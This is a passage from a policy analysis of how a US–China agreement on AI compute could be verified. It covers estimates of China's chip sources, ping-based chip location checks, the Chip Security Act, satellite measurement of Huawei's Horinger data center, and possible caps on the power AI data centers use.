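China has published at least one official total for its AI compute. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that gave the figure as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). An H100 performs about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and about two with 8-bit numbers, so the declared total equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit. Unless an agreement specified the number format, even an honestly declared total would be ambiguous by a factor of two.

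Chinese companies also rent foreign chips that never enter China. Epoch AI left these out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed such rental. ChinaTalk estimates that the rented chips amount to about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, which would make rental the largest of China's four sources of compute. It added up known and suspected projects, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The main project was a large cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American company Oracle operates for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

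| Source of China's compute (ChinaTalk) | Central estimate, H100e | Range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 3.0 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 7.0 |
| All sources | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

The ranges are narrowest where companies publish accounts. The range for rental looks too narrow for the evidence, because ChinaTalk calls rental "the mother of all uncertainties" yet gives it a tighter range than smuggling. This is probably because the author had to choose a range for each project and for the multiplier, and ranges chosen by judgment can easily be too tight. A companion article estimated the total from the compute China's models would need for training and everyday use, and also arrived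 at about 2.8 million H100e. This agreement is better evidence than the agreement between the smuggling estimates, because the two authors worked separately and used different methods. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that its total is correct within an order of magnitude.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers. A reader objected that distance is not much of an obstacle and that Chinese rules on sending data abroad matter more. The objection seems right, because the chips in a training run have to communicate quickly with one another but can all be in Johor while the engineers are in Beijing. A limit on chips inside China could therefore fail to cover much of the computing capacity that Chinese companies have for training.

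The US government has begun to collect better information. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license for overseas data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance on the Commerce Department's scale. An H100 scores nearly 16,000 points, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centers already above it have until February 17, 2027. Nvidia has also started demanding customer lists from neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out. These records could greatly reduce the uncertainty about rentals, although a Chinese customer might still rent through an intermediary. Collecting them requires cooperation from cloud companies and host countries but not from China.

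### How a chip can prove where it is

Smuggling is hard to measure partly because a seller usually loses track of a chip after delivery. Location verification would let the seller or the government check where the chip is later. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method, which uses trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark server sends the chip a message, or ping, and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which shows that the reply comes from that particular chip.

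Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, and the message has to go both ways:

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip after 10 milliseconds. The chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is roughly 1,900 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be in China. Even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometers a second, the limit would be 1,500 kilometers.

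A fast reply narrows down a chip's location much more than a slow one, because congested networks and indirect cables add delay. A reply after 30 milliseconds might come from a chip 3,000 kilometers away or from one in the next town with a poor connection. Landmark servers also have to be near the chips when a border is close. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a server in the city in under two milliseconds to show it was not in China. Using several servers narrows the area further, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

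The method would be cheap compared with the trade it is meant to stop. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that it would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Its researchers think updating the chips' software might cost less than a million dollars and take as little as six months. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers rented from Google. GPS would be less suitable because its signals do not get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

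A successful check shows that a chip was within a certain distance at a certain moment, but not who was using it or for what. A chip in Johor that a Chinese developer rents to train a model would pass. The check is also reliable only if nobody has extracted the chip's key or tampered with its software, and it cannot find chips that were never enrolled, including those already in China.

A chip that stops responding could be broken, switched off or smuggled, but investigators would at least know which chip to ask about and when it stopped. If Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had been subject to such checks, Nvidia could have learned within days which ones were still responding from Malaysia. The checks would not have shown whether the rest had gone to China, but Nvidia would have known about the problem much sooner.

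### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties in Congress want to require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

In June 2026 Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export for use in data centers. The mechanism has to allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Commerce could choose among several kinds:

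- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based location checks with a landmark server;
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

These options would produce evidence of very different quality. A ping can come every hour and depends less on the owner's honesty than a written statement does. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that any single option would satisfy the bill, and that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the amendment's wording supports both points. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, which is why START allowed inspectors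 to visit at short notice. Commerce could fix both problems in its regulations, since the amendment also lets it verify the location of any exported chip and record where each one is and who uses it.

Huizenga's amendment states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips. Commerce could waive the amendment's requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

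Congress was close to passing some version of the Chip Security Act in early December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures for the defense bill on December 3. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. As described, the act would let Commerce require only inventory monitoring, which would be a much weaker check. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defense bill.

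### The industry's objections and China's

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But in an interview reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled Nvidia's technical staff saying, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology works at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this demand circular because nobody can prove the technology works at that scale without first deploying it.

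Nvidia's own conduct has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that had been optional. The tool runs a small program on the customer's servers and combines its readings with signal delays to estimate where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites in person. This shows that the approach works in ordinary commercial use. However, 100,000 chips is under 2% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026, and customers have so far used the tool voluntarily. It is still largely untested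 against owners who want to deceive Nvidia.

Nvidia also worries that foreign customers might distrust chips that report to an American company and buy from Huawei instead. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, apparently in reaction to the tracking proposals. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). In July 2026, Beijing also denounced the plan to add the chip measures to the defense bill, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

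Ping-based checks do not need a kill switch or access to the data on a chip, so the fear of backdoors does not apply to the method itself. China still has some reason for concern, because the checks would show Washington where the chips are, and the software would come from an American company that can update it. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. Washington could then stop a chip from running by withdrawing permission, much as it could with a kill switch.

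Under a US–China agreement, location checks would have to work inside China. The checks in the Chip Security Act are meant to show that chips are outside China, which servers in Malaysia or Singapore can do without Beijing's help. If the United States sold chips to China on the condition that they stay at declared data centers, it would need landmark servers near those data centers, and China would have to allow them. China could also insist on examining the software or running the servers jointly. Huawei's chips would remain outside the system unless Huawei built in a similar feature that American experts could trust.

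## Huawei's Horinger data center measured from satellite images

National estimates of smuggling and factory output do not show where China's AI chips are or how many a particular site holds. Satellite images can help with both, because a large number of chips needs a big building and a lot of power and cooling. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses commercial satellite images to estimate the compute of a Huawei data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The estimate is 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. The images did not require approval from anyone in China, but the calculation also uses several figures disclosed by Huawei or reported in China.

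### From cooling units to megawatts

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can draw. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most large AI data centers have cooling units on the roof or beside the building, which appear from above as rectangular boxes topped with fans. A row of backup generators along the wall and an electrical substation nearby help distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. Analysts need sharp images, ideally with pixels no more than 30 centimeters across, to identify the type of cooling unit and count its fans.

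Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it takes up, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then calculates IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Dividing by the overhead removes the cooling used for power supplies, lighting and other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

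Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The North zone's roofs have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone's buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out of their estimate. Two buildings in the South zone and two in the West looked complete and had dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

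That figure is what the four buildings could support, so Cottier and Bye also looked for signs that the machines were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have colored "ghosts," which can appear when a satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments while the blades are moving. Three of the buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026. The fourth had not, but according to a September notice from the local government, it had completed an acceptance filing, and it will probably start operating in late December.

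### From megawatts to chips

Satellite images don't show how many of a building's racks hold servers, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in a public database, applies a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76%. The three operating buildings account for roughly 225 of the 286 MW, which the occupancy rate reduces to about 170 MW. The rate is for the whole Horinger New Area, the district around the campus, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. If Huawei had filled every rack, the central estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e.

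To infer which chips the racks hold, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei used its own and that they reached the buildings about four months after Huawei sold them. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or about 1,500 watts of IT power per chip. Disclosures from Huawei put the performance of a 910C at around 0.76 H100e:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e

The older chips bring the total to about 81,000. To check whether this was plausible, Cottier and Bye calculated that the site would hold about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold. That share is reasonable for one of the country's largest data centers, but the check is weak because they had used the same sales estimates to set the assumed mix of chips.

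| Step | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the buildings | Four with dense cooling | Satellite images, and Huawei documents describing AI servers on the campus |
| Measure the cooling | 286 MW of IT power | Satellite images and manufacturers' specifications |
| Find which buildings are running | Three of the four | Satellite images, and a local government notice about the fourth |
| Allow for empty racks | 170 MW | Reported occupancy rate for the Horinger area |
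| Infer the chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Estimates of Huawei's sales |
| Convert to a common unit | 81,000 H100e | Huawei's disclosures about performance |

Chip type could be the largest source of error at other Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the Memphis site, which uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, had 1.112 million H100e and 946 MW of IT power in June 2026. That is about 1,175 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 475 at Horinger. If the Horinger racks held Blackwell chips, the same 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e, well above the top of the published interval. Huawei is unlikely to fill its flagship data center with a competitor's chips, but smuggled Nvidia chips may make up a third of the compute in China, and many of the recent ones are Blackwells. Analysts who assumed that another company's data center held Huawei chips could underestimate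 its computing capacity by a factor of 2.5, even if they measured its power perfectly.

Forecasts for Horinger depend more on disclosures. A sixth building was under construction in August 2026, and according to one report it can hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI multiplies that number by the 76% occupancy rate and expects the campus to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. Satellite images show that Huawei is constructing the building, but there is no cooling equipment to count yet.

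### How accurate the method has been

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger's 286 MW, this means a range of about 204 to 400 MW. Based on product specifications, the estimates could be wrong by up to a factor of two, because the same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI's estimates were almost exactly right in two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. In other cases, its results were between 77% and 118% of another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips. However, Epoch AI had used the reference data to tune the model, so these comparisons are not a fully independent test.

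The largest known mistake came from misidentifying equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which look similar but remove much more heat, and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI noticed the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. An estimate only 50% too high might have gone unnoticed.

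Colossus 2 is a better test, because several people counted the equipment and the company later disclosed its own figures. SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on August 22, 2025, and estimated that they could cool roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 in an image from September and also estimated 200 MW. SpaceX reported in its stock market filing that the site's first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of computing power. By June 2026 the site was several times larger, and the estimate based on its cooling equipment was about 850 MW of IT power, some 10% below the 946 MW that Epoch AI adopted after taking SpaceX's filing into account.

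Images have also contradicted announcements. In January 2026, Elon Musk declared xAI's Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI replied within days that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run its advertised 550,000 chips at full power even in winter, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026). Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May, and its later estimates suggest the site did so between early April and mid-June. Its forecast had been less accurate in November 2025, when *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW in February. Analysts can count equipment already on site much more reliably than they can predict when the rest will arrive.

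The other example is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, its developer, Khazna, announced that the building's "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with an image from April 3 that shows unfinished foundations. The steel supports seemed to be nearing completion only in August, when part of the foundation was still bare. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures." The company had planned to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fit the images better.

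In both cases, the company had overstated its progress, which is relatively easy to disprove because chips need cooling to run at full power and a building needs foundations. Under a limit on compute, China would gain by understating what it had. American analysts would then have to be confident that they had seen all the cooling equipment, and any extra units might just be spares.

A dispute over gas turbines at Colossus 1, an older data center in Memphis, is closer to the treaty case because it was about a company exceeding a limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the operator, xAI, had permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but local campaigners hired an airplane and photographed 35 in April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. However, turbines, like the missile silos in SALT I, are much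 easier to count than chips.

Satellite images could support a limit on power better than a limit on computing capacity. The low end of the Horinger interval is 44% of the central estimate. With the same proportional error, if an agreement capped a site at 100,000 H100e, the site would have to appear to hold about 225,000 H100e before Washington could be confident that it had broken the cap. If the limit were 200 MW of IT power instead, an estimate of about 280 MW would be fairly strong evidence of a violation. The margin is smaller for power because analysts can estimate it without knowing which chips are inside or how full the racks are.

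These errors matter much less for the comparison with Colossus 2. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger has only about 13% as much compute. Cottier and Bye reviewed several other leading Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The images are therefore good evidence that none of the Chinese sites Cottier and Bye examined comes close to the largest American one, but they do not show China's total compute.

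### How much warning the images give

Construction usually gives months of warning. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was operating by June 2025, 20 months later. At Colossus 2, the same process took about eight months. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) finds that Chinese builders routinely complete 100 MW data centers in under a year. If Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, the US government would have time to respond to a forbidden site spotted during land clearing.

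It is harder to tell when a finished building starts operating. Epoch AI judged from an image taken on March 5, 2026, that one Horinger building was not yet at full capacity, and saw signs of operation on May 12. The change could have happened at any time in the nearly ten weeks between. High-resolution images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and clouds can spoil them. A government with its own satellites could take images more often, although clouds could still block ordinary cameras.

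Thermal images might help, because a working data center gives off heat around the clock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is enough to show individual buildings and some of the equipment around them. The Federation leaves the use of thermal images for tracking data centers to future research.

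### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from an image. The Federation agrees that satellite images cannot show chips or other indoor equipment, but says they can verify visible infrastructure and construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity. The Federation study's author had contributed to Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent assessment of the cooling method.

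The evidence since then supports the Federation on power capacity and Heim and Pilz on chips. The estimates for Colossus 2 came within about 10% of figures based on SpaceX's filing, closer than Heim and Pilz's doubts would suggest. At Horinger, however, the number and type of chips came from sales estimates and an assumption about which company's chips Huawei would use. Actual power consumption is also still uncertain, because cooling towers can run below full capacity.

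*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Horinger's North zone is a partial counterexample, since analysts used the lack of cooling to rule out buildings of almost the same design. But dense cooling only shows that a building can support power-hungry computers. Cottier and Bye's evidence that Horinger's computers were meant for AI came from Huawei documents, which describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

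### Data centers nobody has found

Analysts can measure only the sites they know about. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage was about 15% in November 2025, when the database held just 13 American sites. Most of the sites it tracks are still in the United States, and its coverage of China may be lower than the world average.

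The search for a data center usually starts with a written clue. Epoch AI learned from The New York Times that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi. It searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A government trying to hide a site would try to keep such clues out of the newspapers, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find large data centers without them, because the buildings can look too generic.

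Small sites are harder to find, and Epoch AI warns that those under 100 MW could add up to significant compute. A site with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 48,000 H100e at Horinger's ratio of compute to power, or about 118,000 with Blackwell chips. Ten such Blackwell sites would slightly exceed Colossus 2. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 data centers in China totaling over 24 GW, an average of roughly 24 MW each. Many do ordinary computing, but American monitors would have to decide which ones to rule out.

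*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that even a site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 MW of heat through cooling towers or large chillers. At Horinger's efficiency, the same compute would need about 21 MW of IT power. This makes Huawei's chips easier to find than Nvidia's, though they will become harder to find if they become more efficient. Aircraft and drones can photograph small sites from an angle and in much finer detail than satellites, but the United States would need China's permission to fly them there or would have to do it covertly.

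Epoch AI cannot apply its model to Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. That is probably right for companies trying to keep costs down, but a government might accept a less efficient building if it was harder to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that existing methods would struggle to find data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. Intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction and could use them to look for data centers.

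An agreement could make concealment harder. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states commit, as in START, not to interfere with each other's remote sensing. For data centers, this might forbid covering cooling equipment or disguising its heat. A state that had decided to cheat could ignore the ban, but a suspicious cover would then itself be a violation, and Washington would not have to prove what was underneath. Another model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants and uses satellite images to check what states declare and decide where to send inspectors.

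Even a well-measured site may have unknown users. Huawei's campus probably serves many customers, and an image cannot show whether a chip is training a new model or answering questions from the public. The users of American sites can also be hard to identify. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* draws on regulatory filings as well as images but lists the site's user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative." Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* names Anthropic as the user with confidence because Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to take all of the site's compute. Satellite images could therefore help verify a limit on the size of data centers, but not a ban on using them for a particular purpose.

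### What China can see of American data centers

China can observe American sites with its own imaging satellites, much as American companies observe Horinger. It can also learn considerably more from public records about American sites than Americans can about Chinese ones. Data centers in the United States normally need air quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permit documents list the number and capacity of the generators, and often include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared power capacity figures from six sources, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

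Companies and utilities have disclosed more about the Colossus data centers than about Horinger. SpaceX's filing gave the type and number of chips at Colossus 2, which Cottier and Bye had to infer at Horinger. For Colossus 1, the local utility published a satellite image that marked two substations and their capacities. The Federation of American Scientists found a third substation, about as large as the bigger of these, and inferred a capacity of about 150 MW. A later statement from the utility broadly confirmed this figure.

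Permits can mislead on their own because they describe plans. In March 2026, Mississippi approved 41 permanent generators with a total capacity of roughly 1.2 GW for Colossus 2. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that none had been installed by mid-May. The site was running on an estimated 59 other turbines, which were visible in satellite images and could produce about 1.3 GW. China could have estimated the site's power almost correctly from the permit, but it would have needed the images to see which machines were supplying it.

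American openness also has gaps. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that state and local disclosure rules vary, so some construction records are not public. AI companies often keep their rental agreements with cloud companies secret. China would also have trouble measuring Amazon's standard buildings from above, which matters because Amazon is one of the largest operators.

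There is much less public information about Chinese data centers. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. ByteDance, which occupies about a fifth of that capacity, is private, so it does not file the annual reports that American regulators require of listed companies. It also rents nearly all of its space, so knowing who owns a building may reveal little about who uses the chips inside.

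The United States government presumably has sharper images and other intelligence that narrow this gap. But the Horinger estimate shows how much analysts outside government depend on disclosures that China could stop. Without the occupancy rate and Huawei's performance figures, they could still estimate the buildings' power capacity but would know much less about the compute inside. American permits are harder to withdraw from public view because they are part of state and local regulation. In a bargain, Washington could therefore ask Beijing to publish equivalent information about China's large sites, such as their power capacity, backup generators and planned buildings, and could then check it against satellite images.

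## China's electricity supply and a limit on power for AI

Outside analysts can estimate a data center's power more accurately than its computing capacity, so an agreement might limit megawatts instead of chips. Electricity is also China's greatest physical advantage. China used 10,400 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). The United States used 4,195 TWh, according to official figures in TechNews' *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026).

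### Three possible commitments

China could promise to supply American data centers with power equipment, such as transformers and batteries. American buyers could verify delivery by counting and testing what arrived.

China could also cap the power its AI data centers use. The cap would probably include a promise to disclose, because China would have to declare which sites it covered. American monitors could check each declared site, but they would also have to look for undeclared ones.

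A pledge not to build power plants for AI would be much harder to check. Satellites can detect a new plant, but most plants feed a grid that also supplies factories and homes. American monitors could link a plant to AI only if it had its own line to a data center or if the connection appeared in Chinese planning documents.

### How much of China's grid AI uses

China had 4,160 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to National Business Daily's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is an increase of about 410 GW. American developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Large power plants are slow to build and visible from space, so China would find it hard to misreport its capacity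 by a wide margin.

China's generating capacity is much larger than its output, however. Solar and wind make up nearly half of that capacity, and from January to October the average plant produced only about a third of what it could have at full power. Demand reached a record 1,551 GW on July 14, according to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026).

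Data centers use a small share of China's electricity. The National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026) reports that "internet data services" used 89.2 TWh from January to October, 40.8% more than a year earlier. That is 1.0% of national consumption, or about 12 GW on average. A forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reported in China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026), puts the data center share at about 2%. The official category may leave out data centers that banks, manufacturers and other companies run for themselves.

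The United States has no comparable monthly count. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They modeled this from equipment shipments and assumptions about how heavily the equipment is used. Canary Media cites a report that puts the 2025 figure at nearly 313 TWh. A year's growth probably explains only part of the difference.

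EIA acknowledged in November 2026 that no source comprehensively measures this consumption. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA wants to survey every data center with at least 1 megawatt (MW) of IT capacity each year from 2027. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), EIA told two senators in April that it planned to make a survey mandatory, but it did not specify in its November notice whether companies must respond. EIA would publish only national statistics, so the survey would not help China check individual American sites.

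Neither the Chinese figure nor the planned American statistics would show how much of this electricity is used for AI. Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) also states that the international figures do not allow a separate estimate for AI.

China's AI power use can be roughly estimated from its chips. ChinaTalk's central figures imply that the country had about 1.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025. If all of them used as much power per H100e as the chips at Horinger, they would need about 3.8 GW of IT power. Epoch AI finds that cooling and other overheads add 20–50%, and that data centers' average power use is typically 60–80% of capacity. AI would therefore use between 2.7 and 4.6 GW. The low end is 11% of Wood Mackenzie's data center figure and the high end is 38% of the official one, before allowing for errors in the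 chip count.

One gigawatt of AI load would be a large data center but a tiny part of the Chinese grid:

| Chinese total | Size | Share taken by 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity, October 2026 | 4,160 GW | 0.024% |
| Record demand, July 2026 | 1,551 GW | 0.064% |
| Average demand, January–October 2026 | 1,226 GW | 0.082% |
| Average use by internet data services, January–October 2026 | 12.2 GW | 8.2% |

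American analysts could not find a secret data center in China's national electricity totals. Chinese households used about 7.4 TWh (6.4%) less electricity in October 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because October 2025 had been unusually hot. Ten 1 GW data centers would use that much in a month. An energy official quoted in Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026) expects national demand to grow by about 600 TWh a year until 2030, and each year's growth would equal the annual consumption of 68 such sites. An extra gigawatt would stand out more in the figure for internet data services, but only if China counted the site in that category.

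### Compute per megawatt

A cap on power would affect the two countries differently because their chips are not equally efficient. The table uses Epoch AI's latest figures to compare Horinger with three American sites, and shows how much computing a 1 GW cap on IT power would allow at each site's efficiency.

| Site | Main chips | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW | H100e under a 1 GW cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
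| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 | 476,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 789 | 789,000 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,184 | 1.18 million |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Nvidia | 769,000 | 636 MW | 1,209 | 1.21 million |

Under equal caps on power, American companies using Nvidia chips would have about 2.5 times as much compute as Chinese companies using Huawei's. China would therefore have reason to demand a cap of about 2.5 GW for every American gigawatt. But if Chinese companies filled those 2.5 GW with Nvidia chips, they would have almost 3 million H100e, about 2.5 times as much compute as American companies would have with one gigawatt. If Washington sold Nvidia chips to China in return for a cap on power, it would have to base the cap on the chips China was about to receive. Smuggled Nvidia chips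 would also increase the compute China could run under a cap, and Washington might not know about them.

The ratio also changes over time. The Horinger building due in early 2028 will use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch AI expects it to add about 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or only about 274 H100e per megawatt. H100e leaves out memory, so these chips may be better than that figure suggests, but by this measure a fixed cap would become more restrictive for Huawei. More efficient chips would make the cap less restrictive, because developers could get more compute from the same megawatts.

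The agreement would also have to specify where to measure the power. If a cap of 1 GW covered a whole facility, overheads equal to 20–50% of the computers' power would leave between 667 and 833 MW for the computers. An operator could gain up to 25% more compute by improving the cooling. A cap on the computers' power alone would avoid this problem, but monitors would need meters inside the facility or an estimate based on its cooling equipment.

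### What power measurements show at a known site

Wasil and colleagues describe monitoring a data center's energy use by obtaining grid data through espionage or by using devices to measure activity on the grid. Analysts could then estimate the number of operations from the energy used. Wasil and colleagues warn that such measurements may detect only large violations, and that the method of estimating operations needs more research.

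If a meter at a site's grid connection showed a peak of 220 MW and overheads were 20–50%, the computers would be using between 147 and 183 MW. That would power 70,000 to 87,000 H100e at Horinger's efficiency, or 174,000 to 217,000 at Colossus 2's. So monitors would also need to know which chips are inside, as they would with satellite estimates.

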